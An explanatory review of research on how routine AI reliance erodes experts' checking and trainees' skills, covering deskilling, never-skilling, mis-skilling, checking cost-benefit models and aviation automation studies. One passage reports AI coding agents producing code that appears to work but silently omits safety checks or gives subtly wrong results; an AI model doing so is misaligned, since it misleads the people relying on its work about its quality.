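# How routine reliance on AI affects experts' checking and trainees' skills

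## What checking is, and how skill can be lost or never formed

People in medicine, programming, accounting and many other fields now hand part of their work to AI systems and remain responsible for the result. This is safe only if somebody notices when the AI is wrong. Three claims about routine AI use bear on whether anyone will. The first is that experienced users check AI output less as accepting it becomes a habit. The second is that professionals perform worse without AI after working with it for a while. The third is that people who learn their trade with AI may never build the expertise that checking needs.

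Suppose a dermatologist examines a mole, and an AI system labels a photograph of it benign. The doctor has perhaps a minute to agree or disagree. If the doctor agrees, the patient goes home without a biopsy. If the mole is an early melanoma, it might be found three years later, quite possibly at another hospital, where nobody will connect it with the AI's label. During those three years, the doctor cannot tell this case from one in which the mole is harmless.

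### Judging an output without feedback

The dermatologist lacks outcome feedback, which is later information that shows whether an AI output was right, such as a biopsy result or a program crash. In the mole example, the feedback is late and lopsided. If the AI labels a mole "suspicious", the doctor orders a biopsy and soon learns whether the AI was right. If the AI labels it "benign" and the doctor accepts this, no one orders the biopsy that would expose a mistake. Over years of using such a system, a doctor could learn a good deal about its false alarms from hundreds of biopsy results but almost nothing about its misses.

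Programmers are better off, since a compiler (the software that turns code into a running program) rejects some faulty code at once. Medicine has no equivalent, Grover notes in *The AI agent-augmented physician*, and people may notice a silent AI failure there within hours, within days or never. But programmers are also less protected than they seem. Grover cites a January 2026 report in IEEE Spectrum that AI agents increasingly write code that appears to run well but leaves out safety checks or gives subtly wrong results.

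Expertise partly fills the gap, because experts can use feedback from old cases to judge the content of a new one. A dermatologist who has seen thousands of moles, many with biopsy results, can look at the border and colour of a new mole and decide that the label does not fit. Losing skill therefore matters more for someone who supervises a tool than for someone who only uses it. "If I lose the skills, how am I going to spot the errors?" the gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad asked in Rosenbluth's 2025 New York Times article, *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?*.

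Expertise was an imperfect substitute even before AI, though. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* cites several studies in which physicians misjudged how accurate their own diagnoses were, and one that linked overconfidence to fewer requests for diagnostic tests. Expertise also has gaps. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, notes that a senior clinician who meets an unfamiliar condition is in something like a novice's position. Clinicians may well want an AI's help most in such cases.

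### The terms

Checking is any effort a person makes to find out whether an AI output is correct before relying on it. Examples include looking up a drug dose, running code, ordering a second scan and working through the problem independently. The effort counts as checking even if it finds nothing. Greengrass observes that a clinician may verify an output as a ritual, without detecting anything.

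Two older terms describe ways checking fails. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that usually works, as when a dermatologist stops looking closely at moles labeled "benign". Automation bias is following an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong, as when a dermatologist sees a mole's ragged border and still defers to the label.

Unaided performance is how well a person does a task without AI. It matters when the system is down, and is also the usual evidence of whether a person still has the skill to judge the AI's output.

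That skill can go wrong in three ways. Deskilling is losing a skill that a person already had. Never-skilling is failing to build a skill because AI did the work during training. Mis-skilling is learning an AI system's errors as if they were correct practice.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports something like mis-skilling in the laboratory. Participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, according to whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all of them samples with a 40/60 colour split. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, the assisted group misclassified 2.2 of those ten on average, against 0.7 in the unassisted group, so even the assisted students usually overrode the wrong label. In a second experiment,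 199 people classified 60 samples, about half of the participants with the AI's help, and then everyone classified 25 more alone. Those who had worked with the AI kept making its errors. A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), found that a warning about AI errors weakened this carry-over.

The participants had learned the rule only minutes earlier, so they had no years of practice to weigh against the labels. The experiments therefore show that people can absorb an AI's mistakes, but they are weak evidence of how often experienced doctors do. Evidence from medical students is more ambiguous. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, describe a randomised trial by Teng and colleagues in which students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation.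 Tsim and colleagues count this as direct evidence of mis-skilling. However, mis-skilling requires that the error persist after the explanation is gone, and the trial, as they describe it, shows only that students were misled by explanations in front of them.

### Where the three names come from

Natali (2025) traces the classical notion of deskilling to Harry Braverman's 1974 account of how employers break skilled work into simpler pieces. Natali distinguishes deskilling from "upskilling inhibition", the suppression of chances to develop new skills, especially among trainees, which is close to never-skilling. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) raised the possibility that doctors would no longer learn skills that medical schools once taught, and treated this as one form of deskilling.

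The three terms reached a wide medical readership that August, in a New England Journal of Medicine review on supervising learners who use AI. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) listed deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling as risks of handing complex tasks such as clinical reasoning to AI. The list has a citation, so the terms are probably older still. As a sign of the danger, the review mentioned a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

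Two other accounts date the origin too late. Greengrass credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the three terms together in a Lancet article of October 2025. Pakenham-Walsh (2025) posted an extract from that article in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* credits a later paper with coining "never-skilling". But Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Centre in Boston, had already told Rosenbluth in 2025 that "we're increasingly calling it never-skilling".

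The later paper is nevertheless the fullest treatment of the idea. Ke and colleagues published "AI-induced never-skilling in medical education" in Nature Medicine in May 2026, as a Perspective, the journal's format for argued opinion. Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore led the work. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, interviewed one of its authors, Nan Liu, and sets out the three processes through which the team thinks never-skilling most likely occurs:

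- **Competency acquisition failure.** The AI supplies the answers, so the student never has to develop clinical reasoning.
- **Calibration deficit.** The student does not learn when to trust an output and when to check it by other means.
- **Metacognitive erosion.** The student becomes less able to step back, monitor their own reasoning and recognise uncertainty.

Tsim and colleagues object that only the first of these is an origin of never-skilling, and that the other two are consequences that build up once AI has replaced the student's own work. It is also unclear how much of the calibration problem AI creates. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 157 first-year medical students who practised on simulated patients, in which between 95 and 98 per cent overestimated their own performance. If beginners are this badly calibrated to start with, poor calibration in a student who uses AI does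 not show that AI caused it. A study would have to show that calibration improves more slowly with AI than without it.

Ke and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence, because no such study of clinical trainees existed when they wrote. They argued from learning theory and early signals from outside medicine. Monnerat, a deputy editor of The Lancet, therefore describes never-skilling as an unproven risk model and a research agenda in the post *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*. Monnerat also stresses that the type of AI may matter. The argument about lost practice applies mainly to answer-giving AI, and less to guided AI, which gives hints and makes the learner do the work.

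Some skills can go unlearned without harm. Tsim and colleagues report an example from Ke and colleagues. Surgeons who trained after laparoscopy (keyhole surgery) became widespread were never taught to operate without it, and they do not need to.

### How many errors get through

Simple arithmetic connects the claims about checking with the claims about skill:

errors that get through = AI error rate × (1 − share checked × share of errors caught when checking)

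If an AI with a 5% error rate produces 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong. A user who checks 60% of the outputs will examine about 30 of the wrong ones. If the user catches 80% of those, 24 errors are removed and 26 remain, or 2.6% of all outputs. The table shows how the result changes as these invented figures vary.

| AI error rate | Share checked | Share of errors caught when checking | Errors that get through |
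|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 80% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 20% | 80% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 20% | 50% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 50% | 3.5% |
| 2% | 0% | does not apply | 2.0% |

The claim about habit concerns how much of the AI's output people check. Deskilling lowers the share of errors they catch when they check, and never-skilling means that this share was low from the start. Mis-skilling is worse, because a person who has learned the AI's mistake will not catch it however often they check.

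The two losses interact. A fall in the catch rate from 80% to 50% adds 0.3 percentage points to the error rate when the user checks 20% of outputs, and 0.9 points when the user checks 60%. By this measure, loss of skill does the most damage to people who still check often.

In the last row of the table, fewer errors get through when nobody checks an AI that errs 2% of the time than when a careful user checks the one that errs 5% of the time. Declining vigilance therefore doesn't necessarily mean more harm, and a user who checks less as a system improves may be behaving reasonably. But the user has to know that the error rate is 2%, and where outcome feedback is missing, somebody must check outputs to find that out.

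The formula counts a misspelt name and a missed cancer as one error each. It leaves out correct outputs that a user wrongly overrules, and it assumes that a user who catches an error also fixes it. It also assumes that the catch rate doesn't depend on the AI's quality, although a better system might make only the errors that are hardest to see. Finally, it assumes that users check right and wrong outputs equally often, but good users try hard to check the wrong ones more often.

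### Less effort, less skill, or attention moved elsewhere

A radiologist who accepts a wrong AI reading may not have looked properly, may have looked and been unable to see the problem, or may have sensibly decided to spend the time on a harder scan. These explanations call for different remedies, but a record of the error alone does not show which one is true.

Reduced effort leaves the ability intact, so the radiologist's performance should recover at once given more time or a strong reason to look. Lost skill should show even when the person is trying hard. To identify a sensible shift of attention, a researcher has to look at which outputs people check as well as how many. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, and a user cuts checking from 60% of outputs to 20% but chooses them well enough to include 60% of the wrong ones. With a catch rate of 80%, errors that get through still make up 2.6%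 of outputs, although the user checks only a third as many. Programmers who turn on auto-approve, a setting that lets an AI agent act without asking the user to approve each step, could be making a similar shift if they inspect the finished code instead. They could also have just stopped checking, and a researcher can't tell which from the setting alone.

A fall in unaided performance may also have causes other than lost skill. After doctors in Poland began using computer-aided detection (CADe), software that marks suspected lesions on a medical image or live video, their adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell when they worked without it. ADR is the share of colonoscopies in which doctors find at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. Rosenbluth collected several possible reasons for the fall. A small eye-tracking study had found that doctors looked less at the edges of the image while using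 the AI. Ahmad suggested that doctors might have lost the stamina for careful looking. The doctors in Poland were also performing about twice as many colonoscopies as before, which could have made them less attentive regardless of AI. Only some of these explanations amount to lost skill. The change in gaze is hard to classify, because a way of looking that works well with the software on may work badly with it off.

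Greengrass points out that severe deskilling and never-skilling can produce the same poor score on a single unaided test, and proposes retraining as a way to tell them apart. People usually relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, so retraining should go faster for a clinician who once had the skill than for one who never formed it. No one has yet tested this prediction in clinicians who use AI.

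## Theories of why checking declines and skill fades

Someone who checks an AI's work less and less may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that checking is no longer worth the effort. Or they may still be trying to check but miss errors because their attention wanders. Better information could correct a mistaken conclusion but would do little to help someone stay attentive.

### When a check is worth making

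Checking takes time that a user could spend on something else. Considering only the output at hand, it pays to check when

believed error rate × chance of catching an error × loss from an uncaught error > cost of checking

Suppose an uncaught error wastes 100 minutes of somebody's time, a check takes 3 minutes, and the user catches 80% of the errors in the outputs they check. If the AI errs 5% of the time, the average check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 minutes, which is more than it takes. At an error rate of 3%, the average check saves only 2.4 minutes, so checking isn't worthwhile. The break-even error rate is 3.75%.

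Checking is less worthwhile for a user who is less likely to catch errors. If the AI errs 5% of the time and the user catches only half of the errors, a 3-minute check saves 2.5 minutes on average, so the user would do better to skip it. Deskilling could therefore reduce checking even in a person who is as conscientious as ever. The same applies to a trainee who never learned to spot errors. Telling that trainee to check everything would mostly waste time unless somebody also taught them what to look for.

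*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a fuller version in which the worker also decides whether to use the AI at all. Its condition subtracts the effort of redoing a faulty task and allows for errors in the worker's own attempt. A small difference in the ability to spot errors can switch the best choice from delegating and checking the output to delegating and accepting it unchecked. Time pressure makes this worse, because a worker who has no time to do the task by hand and little skill at checking will accept the AI's output.

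In the basic version of this model, no one is biased or misinformed, but workers weigh only their own losses, and others may lose more when a task fails. In the main numerical example, the worker loses 6 units from a failed task and the institution loses 12. A worker can therefore calculate correctly and still check too little for the good of the employer or the patient.

In *Counting the Bandages*, independent researcher Lijo (2026) models how long a worker should spend checking AI output, treating checking as a search that finds the most errors in its early minutes. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if it escapes. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI errs more than about 0.85% of the time. Above that rate, an ideal worker who knows the true error rate will leave errors in about 0.85% of outputs, whatever the AI's error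 rate. As the AI improves toward that threshold, this worker spends less time checking, so the work is finished sooner but contains errors just as often. This constant rate of escaped errors depends on Lijo's assumptions about how searching works, and under other assumptions the rate changes as the AI improves.

An experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), cited by Lijo, provides some evidence that people do weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. Lijo's own test used an AI reviewer instead of people to check figures in financial briefs drafted by another AI. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made errors one-tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

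### How missing feedback distorts the belief

Users rarely know an AI's error rate on their own kind of work, so they have to estimate it from experience. The simplest method is to divide the errors they have noticed by the outputs they have received, but this counts every unnoticed error as a success.

Suppose a user has seen 2 errors in 20 outputs and so estimates an error rate of 10%. The user then receives 100 more outputs, with a true error rate of 5%, and has time to check only 20 of them. On average, those 20 contain about one error, and with an 80% catch rate the user notices 0.8 errors. If the user counts all the other new outputs as correct, the running total becomes 2.8 errors in 120 outputs, or 2.3%. As before, an error loses 100 minutes and a check takes 3. A check now seems to save only 1.9 minutes, so the user stops checking. At the true rate of 5%, a check would save 4 minutes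 and still be worthwhile.

Most users in this position would stop checking, because they would have to catch at least three errors to continue, and the chance of that is about 4%. Once a user stops checking, every further output looks like a success, and the user's estimated error rate sinks towards zero. Only outcome feedback from elsewhere, such as a client's complaint, could correct this mistaken estimate.

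A more careful user would give less weight to outputs they hadn't checked. *PA-User* (2026) models such a user in a computer simulation of people reading AI-generated content. The simulated user has limited effort available for checking, and learns less from items accepted unchecked than from checked ones. The table applies the same idea to the example.

| Weight of an unchecked output, relative to a checked one | Estimated error rate | Apparent saving from a 3-minute check |
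|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 1.9 minutes |
| 1/2 | 3.5% | 2.8 minutes |
| 1/4 | 4.7% | 3.7 minutes |
| 0 | 7.0% | 5.6 minutes |

A user who ignores unchecked outputs overestimates the error rate for a while, because the two early errors still weigh heavily. With more experience, the estimate would settle at 4%, a little below the true rate, because the user misses a fifth of the errors even when checking. That estimate is still just high enough to justify continuing to check. In this example, most of the damage comes from how the user counts unchecked outputs rather than from the small number of checks.

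To justify no longer checking, a user would need to be confident that the true error rate is below their break-even rate. By the formula Lijo uses, 95% confidence takes about 79 checked outputs in a row without an error if the break-even rate is 3.75%, and 352 at Lijo's rate of 0.85%. These numbers hold only if the user never misses an error. The user in the example stopped after checking 20 of the new outputs.

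Trusting an AI too much also wastes more time than trusting it too little. Suppose the AI in Lijo's example errs more than 8.5% of the time, and a worker believes it is ten times more reliable than it is. The worker appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses about 33 once the time spent dealing with missed errors is counted. A worker who thinks the AI is ten times less reliable than it is loses about 7 minutes.

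The checking condition leaves out one benefit. A check may catch an error, but it also gives the user evidence about the error rate, which helps with every later output. A user who considered this would still check occasionally, even when no single check seemed worthwhile. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should confirm an AI agent's steps, similarly argues that as agents improve, checking catches fewer errors and its value lies more in keeping the user's trust at the right level. The paper also warns that messages based on optimistic benchmark scores could lead users to overtrust an agent and stop checking.

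It is less clear that real people keep such a running tally. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted to how helpful an adviser was only when the experiment gave them explicit feedback on their answers. Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong on every earlier trial persuaded them as much as one that had always been right. This supports the claim that people need feedback to judge reliability, but it shows that beliefs can fail to respond to errors, not that they drift upwards.

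Advisers' true claims were more persuasive than their false ones only in back-and-forth conversation with participants who were already confident of the right answer. With unsure participants, or with static hints, false claims worked just as well.

Feedback is not always enough either. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes several ways it can fail: a person's stated belief about the AI may not change, may change too little, or may change while their reliance on the AI stays the same. If the last pattern is common, it is hard to explain on the cost-benefit account, in which behaviour follows belief.

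### When attention fails

Psychologists who studied earlier automation put less weight on calculation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that attention plays the central role. Automation complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once, so that their manual work competed with the automated task for attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias also persisted despite training and instructions, and it affected teams as well as individuals.

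This suggests that expertise will not make up for missing feedback. A dermatologist may know what a ragged border on a skin lesion means, but that knowledge doesn't help if they don't notice the border.

Rare errors are especially easy to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. If people search for errors in AI outputs in the same way, they will catch a smaller share of them as the AI improves and errors become rarer, even if they look at every output.

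A better AI can still improve results overall. At the rates in the luggage experiment, searchers missed a tool in 3.5% of all pictures when tools were common and in 0.3% when they were rare. Some of the effect may also be sensible, because a doubtful shape is more likely to be harmless when tools are rare.

Boredom is another problem. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) cited "vigilance" studies from the 1950s to support the claim that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. One traditional remedy was to make plant operators keep a written log of the readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

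The attention account and the cost-benefit account both predict less checking under a heavy workload, because a busy user has less attention to spare and gives up more by stopping to check. But the cost-benefit account also predicts that users will check more when an error would do more harm, or when they are told that the AI errs more often than they thought. The attention account predicts that they will keep missing errors even then.

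The two kinds of failure also leave different evidence in computer logs. A user who has decided not to check won't open the source document, whereas an inattentive user may open it, scroll through it and miss the wrong figure. The inattentive user's log would then look like that of someone who had checked carefully.

Researchers also disagree about what weakens attention. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little of them. Someone who only watches a system would then have less attention to give than someone who runs it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests removing the user's other work, but on Young and Stanton's theory that could reduce the user's attention further. Both may be right if people supervise best when they have neither too much nor too little to do.

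### Skills that go unused

Bainbridge's main concern was that automation takes away the practice that keeps operators skilled. Engineers automate a plant because a machine can control it better than a person, but they leave a person there to notice when the machine fails and take over. Operators used to keep up the skills this requires by running the plant themselves.

According to Bainbridge, experienced operators move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to correct themselves. After a long period of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. This matters because operators take over mainly when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running does.

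Knowledge also fades without use. People retrieve knowledge efficiently if they use it often, and operators learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. They won't retain classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. This was a concern about never-skilling, more than forty years before the term was used in medicine. Bainbridge also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

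*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument that reports no new experiment, and its lessons apply only partly to AI. A plant operator may have to act within minutes with no preparation. A radiologist reviewing an AI's reading usually has longer, can ask a colleague, and still looks at scans every day, so practice does not stop completely.

AI makes the problem harder in another respect, because it can make the judgements as well as carry out the work. Bainbridge anticipated this, arguing that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the human supervisor has no sound basis for deciding which to accept.

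In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue that people need practice to keep a skill as well as to acquire it, so handing the practice to AI risks letting the skill decay. They draw on Robert and Elizabeth Bjork's 1992 theory that disuse makes a memory harder to retrieve without erasing how well the person once learned it. This would explain why people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, an effect that Greengrass's proposed retraining test relies on.

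Cash and colleagues expect reliance on AI to weaken specific skills rather than general mental ability. Training programmes that exercise memory or attention tend to improve the trained task and little else, which suggests that basic mental abilities are hard to improve or impair. A doctor who lets AI read every scan might therefore get worse at reading scans without any general mental decline. Cash and colleagues treat the effects of decades of use, or of use from early childhood, as an open question. Like Monnerat, they expect less harm when the person still does the thinking.

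People may find it hard to notice this kind of decay in themselves. Brooke Macnamara, one of the paper's authors, and other colleagues argued in 2024 that AI hides the usual warning. A surgeon who has not operated for a year knows that they are out of practice. But when a surgeon operates every week with an AI assistant that helps choose the technique, only part of the skill falls out of use, and because the operations go well, the surgeon has no occasion to find out which part.

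Macnamara and colleagues also expected AI to erode skills faster than older automation did, because AI takes over more of the thinking and studies of airline pilots suggest that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. When they made this prediction, they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skill.

Unnoticed skill decay would further distort users' beliefs about how reliable the AI is. A user who has become worse at catching errors will find fewer of them, and without feedback on outcomes, this looks the same as the AI making fewer errors. The user then has a seemingly good reason to check less, and so gets less practice.

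### Skills that never form

The case for never-skilling starts from the fact that the learning methods that feel most productive often aren't. Roediger and Karpicke (2006) asked students to read a short passage and then either reread it or do the harder task of writing down as much as they could remember. The students who reread the passage recalled more of it after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%).

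A trainee who reads an AI's diagnosis is roughly like the students who reread. The explanation makes sense and the trainee feels they have learned it, but they have not had to produce it. The trainee may also put in less effort. Cash and colleagues note that people who can store information externally, such as on a computer, are less likely to retrieve it from memory later, at least partly because they put less effort into learning it.

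Some AI help probably does little harm to learning. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's research magazine, describes a training experiment in which students could request AI help whenever they wanted. The learning losses came from requests on problems that were challenging but within the student's ability. This fits the theory, since students would have learned most by struggling with those problems. If this holds generally, trainees lose much more by asking AI about a case they could just about have solved than about one far beyond their level.

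Practice alone doesn't produce expertise, however. In a 2009 paper, Daniel Kahneman, who studied the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters and nurses use it well, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that cues the expert can perceive predict what happens, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick shares don't, because the market offers too few stable cues, and more years in the job won't help them. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that confidence is a poor guide, since experts can feel equally sure of intuitions that have no basis.

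Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who learn little about the abnormalities they miss. If sound intuition depends on such feedback, it was hard to develop in radiology even before AI.

AI can make feedback less useful to trainees, even though the patterns in moles and tumours remain as regular as before. To learn from a biopsy result, a trainee needs a judgement of their own to compare with it. A trainee who merely accepted the AI's label learns from the biopsy whether the AI was right, but much less about their own ability to judge.

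The theory also allows for AI to improve trainees' skills. A trainee who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's label can immediately compare the two on every case, where previously they might have waited days for a supervisor's comments. That could speed up learning considerably, as long as the AI is right most of the time. Where it is wrong, trainees risk learning its errors, which is known as mis-skilling.

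### Who pays for the training

All this applies only if someone hires the trainee. In many professions, juniors do routine work for lower pay than they would otherwise accept, in exchange for training. If AI does the routine work, senior professionals have less reason to hire juniors.

Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo modelled the bargain behind apprenticeship in 2017. An expert has knowledge that a novice wants, but the novice has no money and could leave with whatever they have learned. The expert therefore releases the knowledge slowly while the novice works for low pay. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, notes that Garicano and Rayo have since extended this model to ask whether apprenticeships remain viable under AI.

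In a relationship of this kind, AI lowers the value of what a half-trained novice can offer the expert. But if it also makes fully trained experts more productive, the novice has more to gain from finishing and will accept a longer or harder apprenticeship. The arrangement fails if the novice's labour loses too much value and the gain from finishing does not grow enough to compensate.

Ide models a whole economy in which people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and each expert who runs a business needs a fixed amount of routine work, which machines and novices share. Novices learn by working alongside an expert and reach that expert's level of skill. They cannot borrow to pay for a better mentor, because a lender can neither verify nor repossess knowledge. Wages also cannot fall below zero, so the best experts have more applicants than places.

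Suppose each active expert needs four novices, and there are as many novices as experts. The top quarter of experts then hire all the novices, so the whole next generation learns from them. If machines take over half of the novices' work, each expert needs only two. The displaced novices move to experts in the second quarter, who previously could not afford to hire anyone. Output rises at once, because machines do the routine work better and more experts are active. But the next generation now learns from the top half of experts instead of the top quarter.

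The effect on growth can be large. If skill follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, in which a few people are far better than the rest, the skill of the weakest expert would double each generation under the old arrangement but rise by only 41% under the new one. Because every novice has a job in both cases, researchers could not detect this slowdown from hiring figures, such as the weaker employment of juniors in AI-exposed occupations that Ide cites. They would need to track who trains whom.

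Several changes to the model reverse the result. If automation also cuts the time each business takes to supervise, the best experts can run more businesses and may train more novices in total. New kinds of work that need many juniors have the same effect. If novices could borrow against their future earnings, they could pay the best experts directly for places that automation would otherwise remove. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better than it fits an expansion of what the best experts can supervise, but calls that evidence preliminary.

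When AI takes over routine work, juniors can lose chances to train even if the work itself taught them nothing, because doing it is part of what they offer a firm in return for training. A law firm that no longer needs anyone to sort documents, for example, has one less reason to take on a junior. This is a reply to the objection that juniors learn little from much of the work AI takes over, such as formatting slides, and that losing it might even free them for something more instructive. Ide's baseline model treats every routine task as equally instructive, but an extension relaxes that assumption.

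The most important assumption is that novices acquire tacit knowledge, the part of expertise that people cannot write down, mainly by working beside someone who has it. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues, which used office closures and later return-to-office orders at a Fortune 500 company to compare engineers who sat near experienced colleagues with engineers who did not. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. If AI could give equally good feedback, novices would depend less on scarce mentors, and losing junior work would harm their training less.

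## What earlier automation did to pilots, accountants and other operators

Engineers automated cockpits and bookkeeping long before chatbots existed, so researchers have been able to study people who relied on a system for years and then had to work without it. Much of what people now expect of AI comes from these studies. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) calls aviation the "best-established template" for how automation affects skill, although it also cites contrary evidence from older tools such as calculators. The aviation studies are small, and some found no harm.

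### Watching a machine that usually works

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that automation complacency harms performance. Forty people took part in two experiments with a simple flight simulation on a PC. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges for faults. Participants were supposed to catch any fault the software missed.

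An earlier report from the same laboratory, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), details what appears to be the first of these experiments. Its 24 participants faced 16 faults in every ten-minute block. In every block, the software caught 14 of the faults (87.5%) for some participants and nine (56.25%) for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates. The experimenters told everyone that the software was imperfect and needed supervision, but also told them to focus on steering and fuel.

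In the first ten minutes, the people with constant software did about as well as those with variable software. After that, they caught significantly fewer of the faults that the software missed. Those with variable software were catching more than 80% of these faults after the fourth block. The rate for those with constant software stayed low, even though they had been good at spotting faults when they did the whole job by hand. When the experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had worked with constant software improved but still did not catch up.

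It made no significant difference whether the constant software was good or bad, even though the worse version warranted closer watching because it missed seven faults per block instead of two. The researchers suggested that people form a fixed view of a device that always behaves the same way, and then stop re-examining it. But each version of the constant software had only about six users, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

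Participants also got lopsided feedback. When they caught a fault, the needle jumped back to the centre of the gauge. When they missed one, the computer quietly corrected it after ten seconds, so they might never learn that the software had failed. The feedback could have made bad software look better than it was. But it can't be the whole explanation, because people with variable software got the same feedback and stayed alert.

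In a study by Parasuraman and colleagues, people whose only task was to supervise the gauges caught faults very efficiently, whether the software's reliability was constant or variable. This supports the theory that people become complacent when other work competes for their attention.

The 1992 report also describes an experiment on returning to manual work. Participants did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one of them automated for ten minutes, then went back to doing it by hand, and repeated this cycle four times. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant drop in performance after the automated periods, but they left open whether longer periods of automation would cause one.

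### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had far longer exposure to automation. They had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The pilots flew a NASA simulator with various systems switched on or off, while the researchers counted departures from the assigned course, speed and altitude.

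Airliners automate several parts of a pilot's job. The autopilot moves the controls, and the flight director shows the pilot which movements to make. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and works out what comes next. Another system warns of instrument failures, and the researchers disabled it without telling the pilots.

| What the pilot had to do | Systems missing | Errors |
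|---|---|---|
| Stay on course during arrival | Autopilot, flight director | 1 of 48 |
| Hold assigned speeds during arrival | Autopilot, flight director | 7 of 48 |
| Hold assigned speeds after abandoning a landing | Autopilot, flight director | 12 of 32 |
| Reach a radio beacon | Flight management computer | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | Flight management computer | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | Flight management computer | 7 of 16 |
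| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | Failure warnings | 12 of 16 |

The pilots could still scan instruments and handle the controls well, though only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. During arrival, they missed 15% of assigned speeds with both off and 8% with everything on, a difference that was not significant. They had more trouble after abandoning a landing, when a pilot has a lot to do at once, missing 38% of assigned speeds without the flight director and 6% with it.

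The pilots did worse at keeping track of the flight. None practised navigating by radio beacon, yet nearly all could tune the equipment and reach the beacon, so they hadn't forgotten how it worked. Their serious errors came later, when they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a mistake. Casner told Inside Science that keeping an up-to-date mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

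The instrument failures tested something close to checking. In 47 of 48 cases, the pilot said aloud that something was wrong. But when the altimeter lagged, five of the 16 pilots did not visibly compare it with the working altimeters in the cockpit. All five strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who compared them. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

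About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew without it or the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing lose the skills it replaces. However, mind-wandering could also cause errors during the test without any loss of skill. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.8.

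The larger problem is that nobody tested these pilots before they started using automation, or compared them with pilots of less automated aircraft, so navigating without a computer may just be harder than holding a course. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings also did no better when the instruments failed, so lack of practice doesn't explain everything. Casner and colleagues think the pilots' training may have covered only a few familiar failures.

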